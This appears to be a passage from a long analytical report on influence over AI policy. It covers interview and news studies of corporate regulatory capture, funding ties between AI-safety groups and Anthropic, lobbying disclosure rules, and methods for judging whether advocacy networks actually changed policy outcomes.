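Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. The most common answers about how companies influence policy were:

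| Method | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
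| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |

A former congressional staffer said one way companies set the agenda is by arguing about technical details, because they have far more data than legislators and can always produce another statistic. The staffer compared debating companies on these details to arguing with the military about strategy.

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the usual charge from opponents of AI regulation. But most interviewees did not think the industry had yet captured American AI policy.

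The counts show in how many interviews an expert raised each method as important, but not how well any method works. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and gave them a prepared list of methods to consider. They also excluded anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. A lobbyist for such a company might have described the same dinner as a chance to correct a mistake in a bill.

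In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of regulatory capture, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

Their results depended heavily on which articles they read. Seventy-five came from Reuters coverage of three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers interested in the subject had already compiled. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from that collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Cases of people moving between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the collection's articles and 5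 per cent of Reuters'.

The patterns were also hard to recognise. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no patterns in common for 35. The final figures reflect what they agreed on after discussing their differences.

Finding one of these patterns does not prove that a law was captured. A company can sponsor a conference or exaggerate what its product can do without changing any policy. The list also includes governments repeating the industry's arguments, but a minister may sincerely believe that regulation slows growth. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it, and they repeat the point about causes in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Their list is most useful as a checklist for journalists and investigators.

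Both studies have funders of their own. Birhane's laboratory names five, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Luminate Foundation. Wei and colleagues worked with the research organisation RAND and acknowledge gifts from unnamed "RAND supporters". Neither fact shows bias, but readers can look into only the laboratory's donors.

### The charges against AI safety groups

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. Over the next few weeks, several critics argued that the alarm came from one network with shared funders and close ties to Anthropic.

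#### Money

Bass (2026), who regards the warnings as "AI Doom", posted an account of the network's finances on X and called for a congressional investigation. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had put shares in the company into the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass wrote that they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, Good Ventures supports organisations that fund both METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

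Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and large donations to AI safety are well established. The claim about a payroll is Bass's inference, and even in Bass's account the money reaches METR from a foundation through other organisations, never from Anthropic. Bass would need to say what share of METR's budget this money makes up to show that METR depends on it, and showing bias would require comparing METR's reports on Anthropic with its reports on other companies.

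The concern is still reasonable. If an evaluator reported that Anthropic's models were unsafe, the shares could fall in value, and the evaluator's funders would have less to give away. Even a scrupulous evaluator could prefer to avoid that position.

Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge in the conservative Washington Examiner, as did the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", and thinks people who once policed social media now want to police AI. The report's main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook posts as alternatives to restoring or banning the account. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on grants for public participation in AI rules. The proposal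 and the appointment are both on record, but they concern one adviser to one OpenAI programme and are weak evidence about METR, which tests whether models are dangerous and does not decide what people may say.

#### Coordination

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a right-leaning student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. The article focused on two nonprofits that had helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter of July 2026: Guidelight AI Standards, run by Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and Encode AI.

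| Tie that Wang reports | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| Hedley joined the effective altruists' online forum in 2015 and spoke at one of their conferences in 2016 | A long connection with the movement |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried | An employer within the movement. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, years before the letter |
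| Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds through another group | Support for the same candidates as Anthropic |
| Encode AI has donors connected with effective altruism | Shared funding, which Encode publishes |
| Anthropic ranks high among sources of donations to Representatives Lieu and Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach | A possible reason to listen to Anthropic. Companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings combine gifts from employees and company political committees |

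These ties make it likely that the organisers knew one another and wanted similar things. People who share a goal usually coordinate, and the letter credited both nonprofits. "Premeditated" is a much stronger claim, because it would require plans from before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 21 July. The timing of Obernolte's bill is poor evidence of premeditation, because he and Lori Trahan had published the first draft in June and so did not write it in response to the breach.

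The same method could cast suspicion on Wang. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987, but that does not show he had anything to do with the article.

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon's resignation was part of an organised media strategy. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level abilities and does not share Coxon's fears. According to Goertzel, Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and so was not an ordinary programmer who had become frightened by the work.

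Coxon had written, "This is not a marketing stunt." Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt, and reported that Coxon left two months short of receiving shares in the company. Someone can give up money for a sincere belief and also take advice on publicity. Coxon's history does not make the warning false, but it matters to anyone who treated the resignation as new evidence from inside a laboratory.

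Open Philanthropy answered a similar charge during the 2023 dispute over AI fellows, saying that the organisation running the fellowship was separate and made its own choices. METR or Encode could say the same, and it would be a good answer to a claim that a donor dictates their conclusions. But it would not explain why groups with the same donor should count as independent voices, which is the more serious problem for an official weighing their advice.

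### Critics on the safety side

Some people who fear advanced AI also think the effective altruism movement is too close to AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading publicly.

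Anthropic's IPO made the problem larger. Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that it created millionaires and billionaires among the company's staff, some of them effective altruists. Shultz dislikes the movement and expects no good to come of this. Whatever one thinks of the movement, a safety group with donors on Anthropic's staff would lose income if the company's shares fell.

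People also move from funders to companies. The public essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) announced one such move. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at the foundation and led research there into the beliefs behind its work on AI, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. The essay also said that communications staff at both organisations had seen the text before publication. Few people who change jobs disclose as much, but the move still adds a personal tie between a major funder of AI safety and a company that safety groups assess.

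The day before the listing, scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signatories included Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who both warn that AI could destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories.

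Safety advocates disagree with Anthropic about legislation too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company's leaked draft of a federal bill might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

These disputes are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single network that follows Anthropic's positions. They do not show that the groups have independent funding, because groups that argue in public can still depend on the same fortune.

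### The same test for opponents of regulation

Investors and companies that oppose AI regulation also have ties to government, and some of these ties are more direct. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm's two founders later became major donors to Leading the Future. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, used to work at the firm.

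Someone using Wang's method could link the firm's money to the administration's light rules. The donations and the job history are documented, but it is an inference that they caused the policy, because President Trump already preferred a hands-off approach. Kupor may also have believed in light regulation before joining the firm, in which case Kwak's distinction between cultural capture and ideology applies here too.

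The voluntary Accord of September 2026 is a stronger case of possible capture than METR. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted commitments that his own company, Meta, would sign, whereas METR's alleged dependence on Anthropic runs through a foundation and other organisations. Whether the Accord was capture depends on what the White House would otherwise have asked for and whether the public needed binding rules.

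Opponents and supporters of AI regulation accuse each other of capture. Opponents say that Anthropic wants strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, while supporters say that investors want rules too weak to protect anyone. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, are sincere when they make this accusation. An accusation can be true even if the accuser benefits from making it, so it needs the same evidence whoever makes it.

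### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The department's head, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, a senior official there and another vice chair of the AI task force, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

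Forlini attributes the attacks partly to the administration's fear of falling behind China and of a slowdown that would hurt the stock market. Officials had just heard the heads of two leading AI companies ask for slower development. It is easier to dismiss such a request as the project of a strange movement than to argue about whether AI systems can escape their developers' control.

Effective altruism began in 2009 as a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Many people who worry about AI have never belonged to the movement, so the label fits only some of the administration's targets.

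The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began. The campaign may not have caused that growth, because Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings came in the same month and could have raised concern on their own.

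The campaign did not keep every safety proposal out of the White House either. The Accord that Trump agreed to at the end of September gave outside evaluators a role, and six companies later promised to hire auditors. The campaign's effects may be easier to find in decisions about who does this work. Congress is reportedly discussing a condition that would bar licensed evaluators from taking money from funders with ties to leading AI companies. A legislator could support that condition out of hostility to effective altruism or sincere concern about conflicts of interest, and the text of the bill would be the same either way.

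Forlini also reports a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. A Republican who supports incident reporting now has to consider whether opponents will link the idea to a movement that the administration calls dangerous. A network that publishes its funding at least prevents a hostile reporter from revealing it the week before a vote.

### What lobbying rules reveal

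Lobbying laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain would bring only some of these ties to light.

| | What the rules require | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lobbyists above certain thresholds register. Quarterly reports give clients, issues, spending and the chambers or agencies they contacted | The names of the officials, staff who spend less than 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying, and most donors to nonprofits |
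| European Union | Lobbyists register before they can meet commissioners or senior Commission staff. These officials and members of the European Parliament publish meetings, and nonprofits declare large donors | Most contact with junior officials and with national governments |
| Britain | Consultant lobbyists register their clients if they contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. Ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations | Lobbyists who work directly for a company or charity, and contact with ordinary members of Parliament |

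Under the American rules, an employee of a safety group who lobbies for one day of a five-day week meets the 20 per cent threshold, but one who lobbies for six hours a week does not, even if those hours include a meeting with a committee chair. The rules also don't treat a fellow whom a nonprofit pays to work inside a Senate office as lobbying that office. The British register would not list ControlAI's or OpenAI's own staff, because they are not consultants.

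Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much. One had attended dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Another thought strict enforcement made the American lobbying law effective. Publishing records of meetings helps opponents see which officials to approach and gives journalists a place to start, but it does not cancel the influence of those meetings.

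#### Funders, recusal and open meetings

Anyone who sends an official a briefing could list their main funders on the first page, including any with a large stake in an AI company. An official who received five briefings listing the same funder could then treat them with suitable caution. Birhane and colleagues recommend declarations of interest for rule-making as well as for academic publishing.

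Recusal means an official takes no part in decisions that affect their own interests. The American conflict-of-interest law for executive branch staff covers only financial interests, and the government can grant waivers. Extending the law to old friendships or shared beliefs would be impractical, because too many officials have them. Wei and colleagues heard that ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise conflicts of interest.

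Many countries make senior officials wait before taking a job with a company they used to regulate, according to *Revolving Doors* (2021). Waiting periods limit the temptation to favor a future employer, but they can also discourage badly needed specialists from joining the government.

Federal advisory committees in the United States normally have to meet in public and keep minutes. A president can avoid these requirements by inviting executives to lunch, as Trump did before the Accord. Publishing the draft two weeks before anyone signed it would have let safety groups, smaller companies and unions object to the wording.

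#### Paying for people without access

Open meetings mainly help organisations that can afford to send someone. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies also accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year. A tenants' group worried about AI in rental decisions may have nobody who can read a technical standard or travel to a hearing.

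Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for civil society, universities and evaluators, along with more technical staff in government. They want outside groups to take part before anyone drafts a bill, because the first draft determines much of what follows. A legislature could offer groups that a rule would affect small grants for travel and technical advice. It could choose recipients by lottery from those that qualify, so that officials couldn't use the grants to reward allies.

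Public money would not end suspicion. The Foundation for Freedom Online criticizes METR for working with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. But an evaluator with several unrelated funders can keep operating if it loses one, which makes it easier to publish an unwelcome finding.

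## Judging whether the network changed the outcome

People who accuse a network of capture and people who praise its success both assume that it changed a decision. Testing either claim requires a comparison with what would have happened without the network, which nobody can observe.

A network's influence often only makes an outcome more likely. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 30 to 40 per cent without losing it any votes. If the bill passes, there is still a three in four chance that it would have passed anyway. If it fails, the campaign still improved its chances, but the result doesn't show this.

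### Why claims of credit add up to more than one

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and would get 36 without outside help. Three groups each win over a different five legislators, and the bill passes with exactly 51. Each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without it. If each claims the law in its annual report, a donor who supports all three and adds up their claims will count three laws, although only one passed.

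If the bill had started with 45 votes, the same three groups would have brought it to 60. No single group would have changed the outcome, because the bill would still have passed without it, but the bill would have failed if all three had stayed out.

| | Bill starts with 36 votes | Bill starts with 45 votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups help | 51, passes | 60, passes |
| One group stays out | 46, fails | 55, passes |
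| All three stay out | 36, fails | 45, fails |
| Laws the groups can claim, added together | 3 | 0 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit into shares that always add up to one. The method considers every order in which the groups could join, one at a time, and each time credits the group that takes the bill past 50 votes. For both bills, each group does so in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This divides the credit fairly, but the donor can't learn from it what would happen if one group closed. Losing one group would have defeated the first bill and made no difference to the second.

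### Five ways to look for influence

The easiest method is to ask insiders who mattered. They know about phone calls that left no record, but they may also name whoever is famous or well liked. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) compared reputation with results on 98 American policy issues. It counted how many organisations on each side appeared in *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. That number had almost no correlation with whether the side got what it wanted (−0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four), partly because listed groups opposed each other on 17 of the issues. A claim of influence looks weak if officials and opponents who took part are interviewed separately and do not mention the group.

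Researchers can also compare what a group wanted with what it got, a measure called preference attainment. This method can cover hundreds of decisions at once, but it doesn't separate influence from luck. For example, the AI super PACs that opposed Republicans in the 2026 midterms mostly got the results they wanted in a year when Republicans lost heavily. A group can also improve its score by asking only for things it expects to happen. If similar groups that didn't lobby got what they wanted just as often, the lobbying probably added little.

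A third approach is to trace wording from a memo into a law. A matching sentence suggests copying, but the memo and the law may both have copied another document, or an official may have borrowed the memo's wording for a decision already made. If the sentence was in a draft that predates the memo, the memo was not its source. Finding no match does not rule out influence. In the invented example of the incident-reporting clause, the lawyer acted on the researcher's point without ever seeing the researcher's words.

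Process tracing reconstructs a single decision step by step and asks what evidence each explanation predicts. Political scientists commonly distinguish four tests, which differ in how much a claim gains by passing and loses by failing:

| Test | Example: did a memo lead to a clause? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The drafter had met the memo's author | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
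| Hoop | The memo arrived before anyone wrote the clause | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The drafter emailed a colleague, "Use the memo's wording" | Very likely | Only a little less likely |
| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting log names the memo as the source | Confirmed | Ruled out |

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the memo led to the clause. The investigator then learns that the memo arrived first, which was certain if it was the cause and 50 per cent likely if it was not. This raises the probability to 33 per cent. Next, the investigator finds the email, which had a 30 per cent chance of existing if the memo was the cause and a 1 per cent chance if it was not. The probability rises to 94 per cent. If the investigator had looked for the email and found none, the probability would have fallen only to 26 per cent, because most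 drafters do not write such things down.

The email shows where the clause came from, but not whether the network changed the outcome, because somebody else might have suggested the same clause a week later. To rule that out, the investigator has to look at who else was advising the drafter and what they were asking for.

Experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without lobbying, because they compare legislators the lobbyist approached with legislators the lobbyist did not. The experiments on briefings in state legislatures found no detectable effect. But experiments usually measure small acts such as co-sponsoring a bill, and legislators who receive a briefing may pass it on to colleagues who did not, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. Similar behaviour in both groups is evidence against influence only if the study was large enough to detect an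 effect that matters.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Famous lobbying battles are a poor guide to how often lobbying works. To include obscure ones too, Baumgartner and colleagues sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports. Organisations that filed the most reports were the most likely to be chosen. The researchers asked a staff lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on, and the answers ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

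| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed on 59 per cent of these issues, so an opponent of federal AI rules could have a good record without persuading anyone. Supporters of new rules risk being judged to have failed too soon. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot, but a donor who judged the campaigns after two years would have missed ten of the 27 significant changes.

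Money was a very weak predictor of success. For individual organisations, the correlations between success and campaign contributions, lobbying budgets, former officials on the payroll, membership or assets ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, so each factor accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes. On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying spending, the side that spent more won 52 per cent of the time.

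Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win at least 60 per cent of the time. It won 52 per cent of the time, but with only 64 issues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 64 per cent. The result rules out a system in which the richer side nearly always wins, but money could still give a modest advantage.

Their own statistical model suggests such an advantage. It compared each side's resources with its opponents' and allowed for other factors, such as allies in government. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the estimated chance of keeping a policy unchanged for two years from 76 to 94 per cent. For sides that wanted change, the same move raised the estimated chance of getting some from 17 to 32 per cent. After four years, the advantage was weaker for sides defending existing policy and had disappeared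 for those seeking change.

Opposing sides often had similar resources, and rich organisations often had allies with little money. Past victories also make a group's current power harder to see, because the group only has to prevent change to keep benefiting. Under the old student loan system, for example, banks made the loans and collected fees while the government guaranteed repayment. The banks prevented changes to this arrangement until Congress ended it in 2010.

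The president's administration mattered much more than money. In the model, a policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not trying to change it, and a 29 per cent chance if it was. This makes credit harder to assign, because a network that persuaded the White House and one that merely agreed with it would look the same in these data.

### Bills that never reach a vote

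Congress does not require lobbyists to disclose which side of a bill they are on, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses those states' disclosures to compare organisations' positions with what happened to the bills.

Lobbying predicted a bill's outcome, especially when it was against the bill. It did not seem to win committee votes, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda. An investigator who looked only at recorded votes would miss most of this, because a bill that the chair never schedules never gets a vote.

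Butler and Miller did not assign the lobbying at random. Organisations may avoid spending money on hopeless bills or join a campaign that is already winning, and a bill's flaws may both attract opponents and cause it to fail. Butler and Miller's findings still suggest where a network should look for its effects. If it claims to have stopped a bill, the best evidence would come from whoever decided not to schedule it.

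Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) reports that Montana and Idaho also have records of lobbyists' positions on bills, and describes a New York bill that would require similar disclosure.

### What a null finding means

David Lowery, a political scientist who reviewed research on lobbying influence in 2013, warned against concluding from the many null findings that lobbying has no effect. For example, two equally strong campaigns can cancel each other out, so that neither appears to move the policy, even though either side might lose badly if it stopped lobbying. Lowery has also argued that organisations lobby for reasons besides changing policy, such as keeping their members. A group that sends a hopeless letter to Congress to satisfy its supporters will show up in the data as a failed attempt at influence.

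These are good reasons to be cautious about null findings, but they do not entitle a network to claim success. A network that says rivals cancelled out its work should be able to name those rivals and point to a time when one side was absent and the policy moved, because otherwise no result could count against its claim.

### What CeSIA could claim

CeSIA, the French group that mainly advises officials in private, faced this problem in July 2026. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, its co-founder Charbel-Raphael (2026) asked readers if they knew who had been behind 14 developments. Two of the questions were who convinced Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI was risky, and who made sure that civil society as well as industry helped to draft the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Charbel-Raphael said that CeSIA had taken part in some of this work.

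The sceptic in French AI policy replied that credit was very hard to measure and that CeSIA seemed unlikely to have caused these outcomes. Charbel-Raphael answered that the list was meant to show how much important work happens in private, and added a note that CeSIA was "not in the vast majority of those rooms". He claimed specific credit only for additions to an international questionnaire, a section of a UNESCO draft, a video interview and an opinion poll. The sceptic said the note settled most of the disagreement about credit.

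The interview and the poll are the easiest to check. CeSIA spent less than a day arranging for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to appear on a popular French news channel, and the video has more than 600,000 views on YouTube. But to show that the interview or the poll had influence, CeSIA would have to identify an official who did something differently because of it.

#### The questionnaire

The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 reporting scheme. Charbel-Raphael says CeSIA added questions to it about whistleblower protection and risk thresholds. The original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has a question about how companies define "unreasonable risks", but none about whistleblowers or thresholds.

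The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the scheme, launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. CeSIA's additions were presumably meant for this version. If version 2.0 includes both questions, the claim passes a hoop test, because the questions were missing before CeSIA's work and present afterwards.

Others were also advising the OECD. According to the OECD (2026), the new version drew on a pilot with organisations from seven countries and on "input from individual experts", whom it did not name. In January, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) had published recommendations for the same framework through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. If one of these advisers had asked for the same two questions, the OECD might have included them without CeSIA, just as the bill in the 60-vote example would have passed without the group.

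A new question also has to change what companies do. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had promised to complete version 2.0. A company could answer that it has no whistleblower policy and then do nothing about it. Comparing its answers over several years would show whether its policy changed, but not whether the question caused the change.

#### The UNESCO draft

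UNESCO had a working group on "red lines", limits that AI should never cross. Charbel-Raphael says that the group's draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and that CeSIA wrote the missing section, which the group added. The earlier draft and CeSIA's text would be enough to confirm this.

It would be harder to show that nobody else would have filled the gap. Red lines for both "uses and behaviours" had appeared in the OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* by September 2025, so members of the working group could have found the idea elsewhere. But Charbel-Raphael also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public campaign, so some of the others who had the idea may have got it from the same network.

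#### Work that nobody outside can correct

The sceptic's remaining objection was that outsiders cannot criticise a bad private memo, so nothing forces the next one to be better.

Privacy also makes it hard for advisers to judge their own record. An official who finds a memo useless may stop replying, while one who likes it may thank the adviser and then ignore it. Even an honest adviser could receive frequent thanks and never learn which memos had no effect.

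These records would settle most claims about private advice:

- the memo, with proof of when the official received it;
- each draft of the official text, starting before the memo arrived;
- submissions and meeting notes from others who advised on the same passage;
- an account from the person who drafted it, given to an interviewer with no stake in the answer;
- the network's other requests, including those that officials rejected.

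Networks are least likely to publish the last item, the total number of requests they made, but it greatly affects what their successes show. Five successes out of six requests suggest that the network is a trusted adviser, while five out of 200 might be luck.

Advisers cannot publish all this straight away without losing officials' trust. They could give dated copies to an outside reviewer and agree to release them after two years, or after the official leaves office. Charbel-Raphael suspects that donors underfund work they cannot see. The reviewer could tell donors whether the work deserved their money without revealing what an official had said.

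### Whether forecasts can supply a baseline

A forecast made before a campaign begins can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose outside forecasters give each of 20 bills a 30 per cent chance of passing, and a network then works on all 20. About six should pass anyway. If the bills' fates are independent, the chance of 11 or more passing without the network's help is less than 2 per cent, so 11 passing would be hard to put down to luck. A single success would be weak evidence of influence, because about three in ten such bills would pass without help.

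This works only if the forecasters leave the campaign out of their estimates, which is difficult if they know the network is about to start work. The network may also choose bills it privately knows have a powerful sponsor. It could avoid both problems by listing 20 suitable bills, working on ten chosen by lottery and comparing their outcomes with those of the other ten. Few campaigners would leave their most important bill to chance, but they might agree to a lottery for minor amendments.

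AI might reduce the work of making such forecasts. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models' predictions using PolicyCast, a dataset built from 1,260 AI policies. It also gives a very simple baseline from a search of congressional records: of 558 federal bills with AI-related titles introduced since 2015, only 14 (2.5 per cent) became law. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some bills are still pending and Congress sometimes adds the text of one bill to another.

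The researchers tested predictions on 99 bills from several jurisdictions, including 38 that had passed and 61 that had failed. They scored each method by averaging the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that it predicted correctly, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| What the prediction used | Score |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was in the US Congress | 86% |
| The text of the bill | 80% |
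| The text and earlier events | 89% |
| A system of several AI agents | 96% |

Knowing only whether a bill was in Congress predicted its outcome better than reading it did. A network that claims credit for a state law should therefore first check how often that state passes similar bills. The 96 per cent figure is less impressive because 64 per cent of the bills predated the models' training, so the models may already have known their outcomes.

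Le and colleagues acknowledge that public records omit much private negotiation. This is partly useful for a baseline forecast, which should exclude the network's own private work, but the records also omit everyone else's. If a governor had already promised a sponsor to sign a bill, a model using public records could give the bill a low chance, and a network that arrived late would appear to have rescued it.

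#### Simulating the politics

Simulating the officials and organisations involved could help test whether removing one network changes the result, but PolicyCast's simulated coalitions are not accurate enough for this. In one test, AI agents playing companies and other organisations made 74 proposals to work together, and 14 of them matched a proposal from the partner they named. In one matching pair, Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership to supply computing power for a federal research programme. Both companies did contribute, but separately, as two of six firms that made commitments to the government.

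Small changes in the instructions also affected who worked with whom. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told the agents to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

Persuasion did not work realistically either. Agents took a particular action 5.8 per cent of the time if nobody proposed it, 35.5 per cent of the time after another agent argued for it, and 40.5 per cent of the time when the researchers listed it as an option without arguing for it. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped. A simulation like this could not show whether a briefing had persuaded a senator or only reminded the senator that a bill existed.

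The agents ran on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may imitate officials better, but their training data also includes more about how past disputes ended. A fair test would use decisions made after the models were trained and record each prediction before the vote.
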